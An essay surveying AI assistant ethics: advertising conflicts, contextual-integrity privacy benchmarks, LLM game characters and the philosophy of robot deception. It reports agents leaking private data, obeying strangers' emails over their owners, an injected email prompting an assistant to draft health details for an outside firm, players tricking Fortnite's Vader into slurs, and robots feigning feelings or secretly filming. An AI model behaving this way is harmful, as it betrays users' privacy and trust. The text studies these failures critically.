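Companies have handled the conflict between advertising revenue and loyalty to the user in different ways. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began the next month with adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promised not to sell conversations to advertisers or place ads next to sensitive topics such as health and politics. Anthropic said in February that its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to help choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. These are the terms as announced, and the companies can change them.

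OpenAI's promise addresses the most obvious danger, which Erickson describes as an assistant favouring an advertiser without the user's knowledge. That is a warning about what could happen, with no evidence that it has happened. Even if every answer is independent, though, some conflict remains. A man who asks how to pay off his debts might get good advice to ring a free debt charity, with a lender's ad underneath. Longer conversations also leave more room for ads. Going without ads does not fully solve this, because a company that lives on subscriptions also benefits when users feel unable to leave. (The section on manipulation considers systems that exploit people's weaknesses to sell to them.)

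Erickson wants assistants to disclose any interest that a reasonable person would think compromised them. For example, an assistant whose provider takes money from payday lenders would say so when a user asks about business loans. Such disclosure is easy to provide and to check, but it is less useful to someone who is desperate for a loan and has nobody else to ask.

### What an employer should learn from a sick note

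Loyalty also affects what an assistant tells other people. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives a standard example: a patient's medical data may go to a physician, but passing the same data to a bank's loan officer would violate expectations. As *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains, the norms depend on five things:

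- whom the information is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- what type of information it is
- the terms on which it moves, such as in confidence or with consent (the "transmission principle")

Changing one of the five can make a proper disclosure improper. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) uses the case of Jordan, who has a chronic illness and has let a coworker talk about it. In different versions, the person asking the coworker is a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. Jordan's permission sounds general, but few people would assume it covered the journalist.

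Suppose Elena, an accountant, tells her assistant, "Let work know I'm off Thursday and Friday." The assistant can read her email and health notes. It finds a letter about a biopsy on Thursday, an old prescription for an antidepressant, a message telling a friend that she might change jobs, and a client call in Thursday's calendar. Being able to read all this does not authorise it to pass any of it on. The table shows what it might reasonably tell her manager and, if she later asked for lighter duties, the firm's occupational health doctor.

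| What the assistant knows | Manager, about the absence | Doctor, about lighter duties |
|---|---|---|
| The dates | Yes | Yes |
| That the reason is medical | Yes, if the firm needs it to record sick leave | Yes |
| The biopsy | No | Only if it bears on the request |
| The old prescription | No | No, unless Elena wants to raise it |
| Her thoughts of changing jobs | No | No |
| The client call that needs cover | Yes | No |

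A suitable message to the manager would be: "I have a medical appointment on Thursday and need Friday to recover. Could someone take the client call?" The assistant shouldn't claim that Elena has flu, since her privacy justifies leaving out the reason but not inventing one. It also must not reveal the reason indirectly, for instance by attaching a calendar entry headed "breast clinic".

A personal assistant usually has to decide how much to disclose as well as whether to disclose anything. To explain a user's absence, it might truthfully say "away", "medical appointment", "hospital procedure" or "biopsy", each of which reveals more than the last. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tests whether models keep to a specified level of detail, because earlier tests mostly treated each disclosure as either appropriate or not.

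The right level can also depend on other people's safety. If Elena were a cook and had been vomiting, her manager would need to know, because she could make customers ill. Contextual integrity works well here because kitchens have a norm of reporting such illness. It gives less guidance where norms are unsettled or bad. In an office where managers routinely demand a diagnosis, following the usual practice would not serve Elena. When the assistant cannot tell what the firm requires, it can show her the draft.

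### How often assistants reveal too much

*Loyal Agents* reports that an early test of contextual integrity, published in 2024, found that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. Newer models still do this. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave assistants 200 tasks, such as writing a message after searching someone's files. They counted a reply as clean if it leaked nothing sensitive and included everything the task needed. All figures are percentages.

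| Model | Leaked, with ordinary instructions | Leaked, with privacy instructions | Clean, with privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3 | 14.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1 | 22.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4 | 30.3 | 47.9 |

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which other models had leaked. What counts as a leak is also partly a matter of opinion, and human annotators agreed with one another on about 78% of such judgements. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the final scoring with access to the annotators' comments. Both models are also in the table, so they helped to score their own responses.

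Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 models on 117 everyday requests involving a simulated calendar, messages, to-do list and other apps. On average, the models leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the task required in 96.6% of cases and leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 managed 81.2% and 13.7%, so a capable assistant need not be indiscreet. GPT-5.4 seemed almost as discreet, with leaks in 18.8% of scenarios, but it had refused 41.9% of them. If L is the leak rate and R the refusal rate, the leak rate among the tasks it attempted is

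L / (1 − R) = 0.188 / (1 − 0.419) = 0.32

The researchers searched for scenarios that tempt models to overshare, and they warn against reading the percentages as estimates of everyday risk. Some of the leaks are also debatable. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check his to-do list and send Nora a message with what remained. It sent her all 12 items, including the vet and the dry-cleaner. This was scored as a serious violation, though the assistant had followed the request literally. A loyal assistant would have considered what Nora needed to know before sending the message.

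When three models were prompted to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, leaks in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages containing everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that deleted sensitive passages afterwards also reduced leaks, but it removed so much else that only 22.5% of messages remained complete. The recipient seems to matter more than a general sense of what is sensitive, which agrees with Nissenbaum's theory.

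*CI-Work* (2026) found that larger models sometimes leaked more private information in simulated office work, and that additional reasoning did not solve the problem. Training for helpfulness can make it worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that, after such training, may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application because it has learned to use everything it remembers.

The risk grows with use. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had inappropriately revealed about 26% of the relevant personal details at least once after 48 tasks. If every task carried the same independent chance p of revealing a given detail, then 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁸ = 0.26, so p would be only about 0.6%. An assistant could look discreet in any given week and still reveal a good deal over a year. Further training kept the figure below 5%, so the problem is at least partly correctable.

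### Obeying the wrong person

In these tests, the request usually came from the user, but an assistant with its own inbox also receives requests from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several LLM-driven agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat server, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, but the agents carried out most requests from other people unless the requests looked harmful, even when the work didn't benefit the owner. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another treated a request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address in its refusal.

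Shapira and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is dealing with and whom its actions might affect. The agent's instructions name its owner, but the model receives that name as text in the same context as everyone else's messages. It cannot reliably distinguish its owner's orders from similarly worded sentences in an email. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken last.

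The study reports individual cases found by people looking for weaknesses, so it cannot show how often this would happen to an ordinary user. The agents also had unusually wide powers, including in some cases full control of their own computers. Ordinary software could prevent some of the failures by checking which account a message came from and holding outgoing email until the owner approves it, but it could not determine whether Elena's manager should hear about a biopsy.

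Instructions about authority can help with such decisions. In another case from *Safe Personal RSI*, an email claimed that a user had to send a summary of her clinic visit to an outside company to get her money back, which she had not agreed to do. Under faulty instructions, an assistant running on GPT-5.6 Luna drafted a message containing her health details in two of three runs. In all three runs with corrected instructions, it summarised the emails and asked her before forwarding anything. A broad rule about who can authorise such things also prevented the disclosure. Three runs are very few, but the correction needed no new model and only required the user to answer one more question.

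## Role-play: what a game character may say and do

A game villain who never lied would be dull, even though an assistant that lies to its user has failed that user. Role-play is speech that the player and the people who made the character understand to be within a fiction, whether or not the software itself understands anything.

### Lies inside a fiction

A smuggler in a game might promise to guide the player's crew to safety and then sell them to the navy. He has lied and broken a promise, but the studio has not wronged the player. She knew that smugglers in such games can be treacherous, she lost only a fictional ship, and she can stop playing. Similarly, nobody calls a poker player dishonest for bluffing, because his opponents chose to play a game that allows it.

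A game character may make false statements about the story but not about the product, just as a poker player may bluff about a hand but not lie about what the chips are worth. If a smuggler in the game tells the player that her progress will be saved when she quits, and it isn't, she loses hours of play.

When an LLM generates a game character's lines, players may not be able to tell the character's lies from the model's mistakes. A writer who scripts a lie usually arranges for the player to find out. But an LLM-driven smuggler may mention treasure under a bridge where no designer put any, and no later scene will explain why a player who dug there for half an hour found nothing.

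The excuse therefore depends on the player taking the words as fiction and on their consequences staying inside the game.

### Where the excuse ends

A merchant in a game may claim that a sword is his last when he has fifty. If the sword costs game gold, that is haggling. If it costs money, it is a false statement about stock in a real sale. This can come up in *Fortnite*, where people who build their own games, called islands, can sell things inside them. Epic Games (2025) added a set of rules for such sales. The merchant can keep his accent and his bad temper, but what he says about the price, the stock and the item has to be true, and the payment belongs on an ordinary screen outside the fiction. (The section on manipulation deals with characters that press players to stay or spend.)

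A player's personal data is real even when she gives it to a fictional character. A wizard who asks for her true name and the town of her birth is collecting answers to common security questions. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) forbid islands to request or gather personal information. The wizard can follow this rule and stay in character. If a player volunteers her address, he can change the subject in character while the software leaves the address out of its notes. He should drop the role if she asks who can hear her. "Only the ravens" would be false, because Google's cloud service processes what players say to Epic's characters. He should also tell her that Epic doesn't store the audio, according to Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026).

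Dropping the role may not help much when a child doesn't understand that the game is fiction. A five-year-old might lie awake after a villain growls that he will find her wherever she hides. If he then says that he is only a character in a game, she has no particular reason to believe the reassurance over the threat, because both come in the same voice. It is better to prevent the threat. Epic requires each persona to suit the island's age rating and does not accept islands aimed mainly at children under 13, but younger children may still play. A designer who expects younger siblings to play can rule out threats that reach beyond the game, such as "I know where you live", with very little loss. The villain should still stop if a child is plainly frightened, and a parent can explain that he isn't real.

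Real distress is the clearest reason for a game character to drop its role, and often the hardest to recognise. Suppose a player tells her pirate companion, "I don't want to be here any more." She may want to leave the island, be speaking for a heroine who has lost her ship, or be thinking of suicide. The pirate should step out of his role to ask whether she means the game or herself. If she means herself, the software should stay out of character and show her how to reach a crisis line.

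How sure should the software be before it interrupts? Let p be the chance that she means it, h the harm of missing a real crisis and a the annoyance of a needless question. Asking is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × a, or p > a / (a + h)

If h is a thousand times a, the software should ask whenever the chance exceeds about one in a thousand. In a tragedy whose characters talk of death in every scene, it would interrupt constantly, and players would learn to click past the interruptions. Mentions of things outside the story, such as school or a real parent, would be a better trigger than gloomy words alone.

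Emotion recognition does not solve the problem of telling acted feelings from real ones. *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatNPC, a game companion built by researchers at Sony and Bournemouth University. ChatNPC matches each line the player speaks to the closest in meaning of 28 emotion labels and adapts its reply accordingly. That may well make it more responsive to a frustrated player. But a player who acts out despair and one who feels it can use the same words, and would then get the same label.

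### Fortnite from Darth Vader to do-it-yourself characters

Epic's Darth Vader, released in May 2025, was the first large public test of an LLM-driven villain. Within hours, players tricked him into saying slurs, including a homophobic one, as Insider Gaming reported, and Epic issued a series of quick fixes. Vader answered voice and text chat from nearby players, according to the entertainment news site Dark Horizons. The fiction does not excuse the slur, because other people in earshot had not asked for it, even though the player who tricked him had, and the word insults real people whoever says it.

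LEGO Fortnite, the game's toy-brick version, then took a more cautious approach. Its AI-voiced characters react to what players do, but players cannot speak to them. According to Brick Fanatics' *LEGO Fortnite introduces AI-voiced characters in Brick Life*, this reduces the risk of inappropriate remarks but does not remove it. Within days, a clip spread in which a character called Noir appeared to swear at a player's dance. The game's account replied that he had said "royal flush of funk" without pronouncing the "n" properly.

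In April 2026, Epic released a tool called conversations that lets island developers write a persona and pick a voice for a character players can talk to. As with Vader, Gemini composes the replies, and Epic has added safety layers. Under the tool's rules, developers may not create a persona that is designed to give medical or mental-health guidance or that plays a date or romantic partner. They also may not try to get around the safety systems. The maximum penalty is loss of the developer's account.

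*Mehr als ein kleines Gimmick*, by the games writer Bauer, presents these bans as Epic's answer to the trouble with Vader. They are a poor fit, because they restrict developers rather than the players who tricked Vader, and a ban on romance would not have stopped a slur. To prevent slurs, Epic has to rely on the safety layers and its older language rules.

The romance ban is stricter than Epic's rules for other content, which allow romantic themes within limits. A developer can script a love story but cannot let a player talk freely with a character who plays her boyfriend. That is a sensible distinction, because Epic can read a script in advance, while in open dialogue the player supplies half the scene and may be twelve. (The section on companionship covers attachment to romantic characters.)

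The ban on medical guidance leaves more unclear. A village healer who treats dragon burns probably isn't "designed to provide" medical guidance, and a pirate certainly isn't, but a player can ask the healer about a real burn, and a player in distress may confide in the pirate. The ban covers how a persona is designed, so it doesn't settle how either character should answer.

Developers have been able to publish islands with these characters since 30 July 2026. Two weeks earlier, Epic had given 36 of its own characters fixed voices and personalities, and it then stopped developers from editing some of them, as Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) had announced. The voices come from independent professional actors who agreed to this use. The American actors' union had criticised the Vader character for taking work from actors who had voiced him in earlier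 games. It is unclear whether the new actors belong to a union, according to VGC's *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs* (2026).

There is little public evidence yet of how the published characters behave. Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite ecosystem updates and release notes* describes two new statistics for developers, the percentage of players who used the feature at least once and the average number of times they used it. A character that keeps players talking by insulting them would score well on both. Developers will need other data to find out whether a character upset anyone or broke a rule.

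### Whether free conversation improves a game

*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scripted game characters with characters run by a language model. The researchers built a game, *Campus Culture Week*, in which the player is a new student who must organise a week of events. Its seven parts include small talk, making a friend, finding a lost key, arguing for a budget and designing a poster. They randomly assigned 130 young adults to two versions, 65 to each. In one, players chose from prepared lines and the characters gave scripted answers. In the other, players typed whatever they liked and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers.

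After each part, players rated how much effort, time pressure and frustration it had involved. This cognitive load was 0.79 points higher in the LLM version on a seven-point scale. The table shows average ratings from the end of the game, on the same scale.

| What players rated | Scripted | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 |
| Freedom to act on their own ideas | 5.07 | 5.74 |
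| Effort of putting things into words | 3.60 | 4.75 |
| Uncertainty about how characters would respond | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Ease of use | 6.10 | 5.41 |
| Trust in the characters' replies | 5.85 | 5.47 |
| Sense of a real, responsive character | 5.40 | 5.48 |

The differences in overall experience and in the sense of a real character could easily be due to chance, while the others are statistically significant. Players thus felt freer with the LLM but did not enjoy the game measurably more. Based on the published test statistic, the true difference in overall experience plausibly lies between −0.42 and +0.09, so a large gain in this game is unlikely. However, the measure put open dialogue at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it combined absorption in the game with questions about whether players had performed well and known what to do. A harder but more interesting conversation could therefore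 score lower.

Much of the extra load came from designing the poster. Players of the scripted version rated the load of that part at 3.04, while players of the LLM version, who had to describe what they wanted, rated it at 5.14. In the other six parts, the average gap was only 0.56.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the LLM from the effect of typing. Typing a sentence takes more effort than clicking on one, whether a person or an LLM writes the reply, and a spoken version might have produced different results. All players also went through the parts in the same order, in one session, with a small model that was already a year old. The results give studios reason to be cautious about replacing menus with a text box, but they do not show that players would tire of a better character after a month.

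### Six compliments

In the part about making a friend, the player has to win over a fellow student. The prompt that Hsu and colleagues wrote for this character includes a friendship score. It starts at 20, and at 100 the character agrees to become the player's partner in later parts. After each remark, the LLM outputs a change, normally between −5 and +15. The smallest number of turns is therefore

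(100 − 20) / 15 = 5.33, rounded up to 6

The player needs only six remarks that get the model's most favorable response. The prompt calls for natural, sincere and tactful conversation, but only the model judges sincerity, and it does so from the player's words alone. In a sample exchange from the paper, the player first tells the character how beautiful she looks, and she replies that he is making her blush.

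The limits also make the penalty for rudeness small, because one perfect compliment makes up for three of the worst insults. A player who alternated the two would gain 10 points every two turns, reach 90 after fourteen turns and win a partner on the fifteenth. A real student wouldn't put up with seven insults for the sake of eight compliments. The model might refuse to give full marks to a player who had just insulted the character, but the limits don't require it to.

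Players can raise such a score by saying pleasing things, but keeping a promise earns them nothing unless they mention it. That may be all the designer wants in a light game. If players are supposed to take the friendship seriously, the game could award points for deeds that ordinary software can check, such as turning up with the posters, and deduct more points for a betrayal than it awards for a compliment.

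The same prompt requires the character to stay in role at all times and never mention AI. That is harmless in an experiment with adult volunteers, but a studio that reused the prompt in a game on public sale would have to add the exceptions for distressed players and for questions about who is listening.

### Events that players only narrated

Another weakness that players found in *Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game where they can type to characters, is that some characters accepted events that a player merely narrated. Suppose a widow in such a game wants her stolen ring back, and the player types "(He hands her the ring.)" although the game's record shows no ring in his bag. The model continues from text that now includes this sentence. In the stories and online role-play that models learn from, text in brackets usually describes what really happens, so the most likely continuation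 is that the widow tearfully thanks him for the ring.

In a tabletop game, the game master separates what players say from what happens. If a player says he hands over a ring, the game master checks whether he has one. Software can do the same by keeping the record of objects outside the model and releasing a reward only if the record shows that the player has the object. The widow can then stay in character and say that his hand is empty. Epic's tool allows this division. In Epic's example, a player who wants to enter a tournament must reach a certain level and also persuade a guard. Ordinary code can verify the level regardless of what the player says, but the model decides whether the guard is persuaded, and players will certainly test that decision.

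Whether the trick does any harm depends on the game. If someone playing alone cheats a fictional widow, nobody else suffers, and many people will find it funny. If the reward gives the player an advantage over other players, the trick is cheating in the ordinary sense. In the experimental game *1001 Nights*, which Adjeisah and colleagues mention, the aim is to trick a king into naming a weapon, which then becomes real in the game.

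### What researchers have built so far

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) searched three research databases and analysed 42 papers published since 2023. Thirteen of the systems (31%) had long-term memory. Characters routinely contradicted themselves within a session, and none of the systems stayed consistent over many sessions, so a villain might forget that he had betrayed the player.

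Only seven papers measured delays. With large models running on remote servers, responses took 2.6 to 15 seconds, while players usually expect an answer in under a second. In the study with the 15-second delay, 40% of participants complained about waiting. These figures come mostly from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so current models may be faster. Fourteen papers used smaller or lighter models instead, but none measured how much this reduced quality.

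The most common safety concern was hallucination, in which a model invents facts such as the treasure under the bridge. It was raised in 13 papers, and 26 listed it as an unsolved problem. Only two of the 42 papers built a runtime guardrail into the system. Thirty-seven relied on the persona prompt to keep the character in line, which takes almost no extra work but is easy for a determined player to get around. About half the papers describe agents that never meet a player, such as ones that explore *Minecraft* for research, and these need a guardrail less. However, Mian and colleagues found safety coverage about equally poor in both halves. Their search left out unpublished industry work, so commercial games may be better protected than the prototypes.

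### The case for writing the lines first

Many designers prefer scripted dialogue, mainly because a studio can then check every line rather than a sample. Mian and colleagues give the example of a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with its characters, which makes 50 million replies a day. If one in a million were a slur, players would hear 50 slurs every day. The studio also has to tell a ratings board what the game contains, which is hard to do for lines nobody has read.

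Scripts are also easier to maintain. A tester who finds a broken line can fix it and be sure it stays fixed, whereas a small change in context can alter an LLM's answer even at its most predictable setting. A saved game has to restore what a character said if the plot depends on it. The company that runs the model may also withdraw it while people are still playing the game.

The quality of the scene also matters. In both versions of *Campus Culture Week*, players most often named the argument over the budget as the moment that felt like contact with a real character (19 of 65 players with scripted lines and 17 of 65 with the LLM). A writer can prepare for such an argument because its aim and likely turns are known. Players of the scripted version also thought prepared options suited detective work, where the options kept the reasoning clear.

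When Hsu and colleagues asked all 130 participants about the drawbacks of scripted characters, 41 mentioned rigidity and 25 mentioned the limits on what they could say. Ninety named freedom as an advantage of LLM characters, though half of those asked had not tried one in the experiment. Players who had used the LLM thought free typing suited small talk and friendship best and cooperative tasks worst, since a few fixed commands were enough for those tasks.

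Some designs use an LLM without letting it speak to players unsupervised. In BPST, a system Mian and colleagues describe, an LLM writes several versions of each line in different emotional tones before the game's release. During play, a simple algorithm takes less than a second to choose a version based on how the conversation is going. If a game had 2,000 lines in five tones each, an editor who read 500 versions a day could approve all 10,000 in 20 working days. The player still cannot say anything the writers did not foresee, but the character can sound hurt or amused at the right moment.

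A studio can also combine free conversation and scripted scenes in one character. A smuggler could chat freely about the weather and the price of rum, where a mistake does little harm and players enjoy the freedom. A writer would still script the scene in which he sells the crew to the navy, because the writer knows what the lie is for and when the player should discover it.

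## Deception: whether a machine's show of feeling misleads

Deception means causing or sustaining a false belief, whether about the world or about the agent itself. A care robot that says "I missed you" when a widow comes home deceives her if she believes it. Unlike a player talking to a treacherous smuggler in a game, she may not think of the exchange as a game. Philosophers disagree about how often companion robots deceive people, and about whether it is wrong when the false belief makes a lonely person feel better.

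### The case against robot companions

The best-known argument comes from Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?* Robert Sparrow is a philosopher and Linda Sparrow a consultant on aged care. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who feel loved or cared for by a robot usually do so because they believe, consciously or not, that it has qualities it lacks.
2. The robot does not care about them. At best it simulates care.
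3. People want to be loved, and not merely to believe that they are. A false belief of this kind therefore leaves them no better off, and can harm them.
4. It is wrong to set out to deceive people, even to make them happy, because this treats them as objects to manipulate.
5. It is therefore wrong to give people robots for emotional care and companionship.

The claim about what people want relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Most people would not swap their real life for a machine's convincing illusion of a much better one. Sparrow and Sparrow add that people who are wrong about the world are less able to get what they want from it. For example, a woman who thinks her robot is a friend might stop ringing her sister.

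They also claim that everyone has a duty to see the world as it is, and that failing to do so is a minor moral fault. This is the least persuasive part of the argument, since few people would blame someone with dementia for such a mistake. The rest of the argument works without it. They concede that, all else being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad, and that there would be nothing wrong with robot friends that really had feelings.

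Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, share some of these concerns. They add that robot toys may infantilise older people, a criticism also made of the dolls some carers give to people with dementia. But they conclude that the deception argument "oversimplifies the issue", because it isn't clear that the benefits of companion robots depend on deceiving anyone.

### Comfort without belief

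An owner can know exactly what a robot is and still enjoy its company, just as readers cry over characters they know are invented. Dorothy Perry knows that her dog Buttons is a robot, so its bark could deceive only the people outside.

Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated this reply in a footnote. They accept that a robot may amuse people without deluding them, but they compare the benefit to that of an interesting view from a window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact. They also count unconscious reactions as part of the delusion, which makes their claim hard to test. The students who were polite to Nass's computer reacted to it socially while denying it, but if every such reaction counted as a delusion, crying over a novel would also count as one.

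The comparison with novels is a strong reply to the claim that comfort must rest on a false belief. But a reader can close a novel, and its characters don't talk to her. A robot that talks to its owner all day gives fewer reminders that its concern is a performance.

Some benefits don't depend on what the owner believes about the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey cite the case of an 84-year-old man who talked much more to his children after he was introduced to an Aibo robotic dog, because it gave them something to talk about, as a jigsaw might also have done.

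Researchers know little about what older owners believe. In studies by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, preschool children gave similar answers to questions about an Aibo robot dog and a stuffed dog, but treated them differently. They were rougher with the stuffed dog and tried more often to get the robot to respond to them. In another study, children said that a live dog was more likely than an Aibo to have thoughts and feelings, yet most of them played with the Aibo as if it were a real dog. People's answers about a robot can therefore suggest different beliefs from their behaviour towards it, so neither a questionnaire nor a video recording is enough to establish that someone has been deceived. These studies also tested children with toys that could not hold a conversation, so the results may not apply to older people or to robots that can talk.

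### Whether it helps to tell people

Telling people how a robot works may not correct their false beliefs about it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle and colleagues studied children who met Cog and Kismet, two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers spent some time showing the children how the robots worked and emphasising the machinery. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, the children still saw the robots as "sort of alive" and as possible friends.

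The result fits two readings. The explanation may not have corrected the children's false belief, which would make disclosure a weak safeguard. Or the children may have fully understood it and still wanted to be friends with a machine, in which case they were not deceived.

The chatbot experiments by Ruben, Cheng and their colleagues suggest that disclosure lowers people's opinion of a message more than it reduces its influence on them. But the participants read a few messages from a system they had no history with. Someone who has lived with a companion robot for two years may react differently.

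A notice that says "this is an AI" may also miss the point on which the owner is mistaken. The widow probably knows that her robot is a machine. What she may not know is whether it misses her. A more useful disclosure would tell her that the robot does nothing while she is out except wait for a sensor to detect her return. (Some laws require companies to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, which a later section covers.)

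### Whether the feeling has to be real

Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that robots will ever really care. In their view, wiping away a friend's tears means something partly because the person doing it can also suffer and die. A robot does not share these frailties, so it cannot respond to them in the right way.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replies in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* that the expectation that every expression of emotion should come from a true inner self is a modern, Romantic ideal. Buddhist and Confucian thinkers, for instance, do without such a self. He suggests asking instead whether an emotional response is appropriate to the situation, which people and robots would have to learn case by case. People already judge much of ordinary life this way, and don't accuse a nurse of deceit for sounding calm when she is worried.

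This is convincing for manners but less so for friendship. If the widow discovered that a friend of ten years had never felt anything for her, she would think he had deceived her, even if he had always behaved appropriately. Coeckelbergh partly allows for this, saying that how deep a robot's emotions need to seem depends on how personal its role is. He also advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that prompt accusations of deception.

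In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher defends a view he calls ethical behaviourism. People cannot look inside their partners' minds, so they judge love by how a partner behaves. Similarly, if a robot consistently behaved like a friend in every respect, its owner would be justified in treating the friendship as genuine. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher takes no position on what feelings are. His test requires more than a humanlike appearance. Eyes painted on a robot are no reason to think it can see, but it would be evidence of sight if the robot's gaze followed people around the room and it could describe what they were wearing.

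An LLM learns from a great deal of text in which people express affection, so it would produce affectionate sentences whether or not it felt anything. These sentences are therefore weaker evidence of feeling than they would be from a person. The Sally-Anne story raised the same problem. A company can also train a robot to match its words with attentive behaviour.

Some claims about feelings can be checked without a theory of consciousness. If a robot tells a widow "I missed you" when she comes home, the claim implies that something went on in the robot while she was out. If its software was idle until she opened the door, the claim is false under any theory of consciousness. "I'm glad you're back" is much harder to assess.

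### Whether anyone has to intend it

Coeckelbergh also points out that current robots have no intentions, so they cannot intend to deceive. Their designers usually want people to communicate with them naturally. Even an intentional illusion can be harmless, he adds, since nobody objects to showing young children a film with talking rabbits. *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares machines that create illusions to stage magic. In the strongest version of this reply, the illusion is a performance in which the user takes part, much as an audience enjoys a trick without believing in magic. That fits an owner who chose her robot and knows what it is, but not a confused resident who wakes up with a robotic seal on her lap and never agreed to take part.

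Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception does not require intention. They focus on the person who ends up with the false belief, and hold that deception by robots is wrong when it harms individuals or society. For example, people who overestimate what a robot understands may trust it with the care of someone vulnerable. This answers Coeckelbergh's point about designers, but it also means that a companion robot that creates a harmless illusion would not be wrong, whereas Sparrow and Sparrow would consider it wrong.

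The most harmful false belief may be the family's rather than the owner's. In their earlier paper, Sharkey and Sharkey imagine relatives who feel less guilty about leaving a grandmother alone because she has the robot to talk to. They may convince themselves that the robot is a substitute for a visit, even if she knows it isn't.

Coeckelbergh accuses the critics of paternalism because they tell people who are happy with their robots that the experience is an illusion. Sparrow and Sparrow reasonably answer that a representative group of older people should question both roboticists and critics at length, and then vote on whether they want such robots. The choice must include more human care, which society could pay for, and not just a robot or nobody. Sparrow and Sparrow expect that the group would reject most of the proposed uses. Their proposal lets the people concerned decide, but it excludes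 those who can no longer follow the discussion.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher says that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some further purpose of the robot or of a third party. The signal can be a sentence, a glance or the robot's appearance. He distinguishes three kinds by what the signal is about:

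- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon.
- Superficial state deception suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks. When a resident grips its arm too tightly, the robot cries out in pain so that she will let go.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability that the robot has. The robot turns its eyes away while a resident undresses, but goes on filming her with another camera.

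Danaher thinks that lies about the outside world should be judged by the same rules whether a robot or a person tells them. Because of his ethical behaviourism, he does not regard most shows of feeling as deception. However, a single cry of pain from a robot that otherwise shows no sign of being hurt would fail his test of consistency.

He considers hidden abilities the most serious kind of deception because they can amount to betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes "thin" relations, such as buying something in a shop, from "thick" ones, such as family and friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. A companion robot's friendly behaviour encourages its owner to form a thick relation with it. If the robot secretly records her for a company, it exploits the trust this behaviour has built. A hidden camera in a shop may record just as much, but it doesn't exploit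 that kind of trust.

Critics who call all friendships with robots fake can probably still explain what is especially wrong with the hidden camera. Danaher thinks they cannot, because a robot can betray a friendship only if the friendship was genuine. But a con man who only pretends to be a widow's friend to get at her savings does her a serious wrong, because her trust was real. There is also a practical reason to rank hidden abilities as the worst kind of deception. A robot's owner can ask herself whether it really misses her, but she cannot protect herself from a camera she doesn't know about.

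Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested how people judge the three kinds. Almost 500 participants rated scenarios described in PsyPost's *Robots that lie*. One was the lie about the late husband, another had a robot housekeeper secretly filming a visitor, and the third had a shop robot falsely complaining of pain while moving furniture. Participants disapproved most of the filming, and many blamed the robot's owner or maker for it, ScienceBlog reported. They found the lie about the husband most acceptable, followed by the complaint of pain.

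This supports Danaher's view of hidden abilities, but participants did consider the complaint of pain deceptive. The lie about the husband was also meant to spare someone grief, while the filming was not, so people may have been judging motives more than kinds of deception. Danaher himself gives the example of a medical robot that misleads patients about their health to sell them treatment. That is also a lie about the outside world, and few people would excuse it.

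### Who will feed the seal?

Suppose Edith, who has advanced dementia, spends most afternoons with PARO, the robotic seal, on her lap. She believes it is alive, and at bedtime she asks who will feed it. The table compares some possible answers. The last two rows involve an imaginary version of PARO that can talk.

| Answer | Is it true? | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Son: "It's a robot, Mum. It doesn't eat." | Yes | Relief, or embarrassment and the same question tomorrow |
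| Nurse: "I've given him some fish." | No | Edith settles, but may offer the seal her own fish tomorrow |
| Nurse: "I'm seeing to him now. He'll be fine until morning." | Yes, if she charges it | Edith settles and still believes the seal is alive |
| Seal: "I'm hungry." | No | Edith worries, or gets up to find food |
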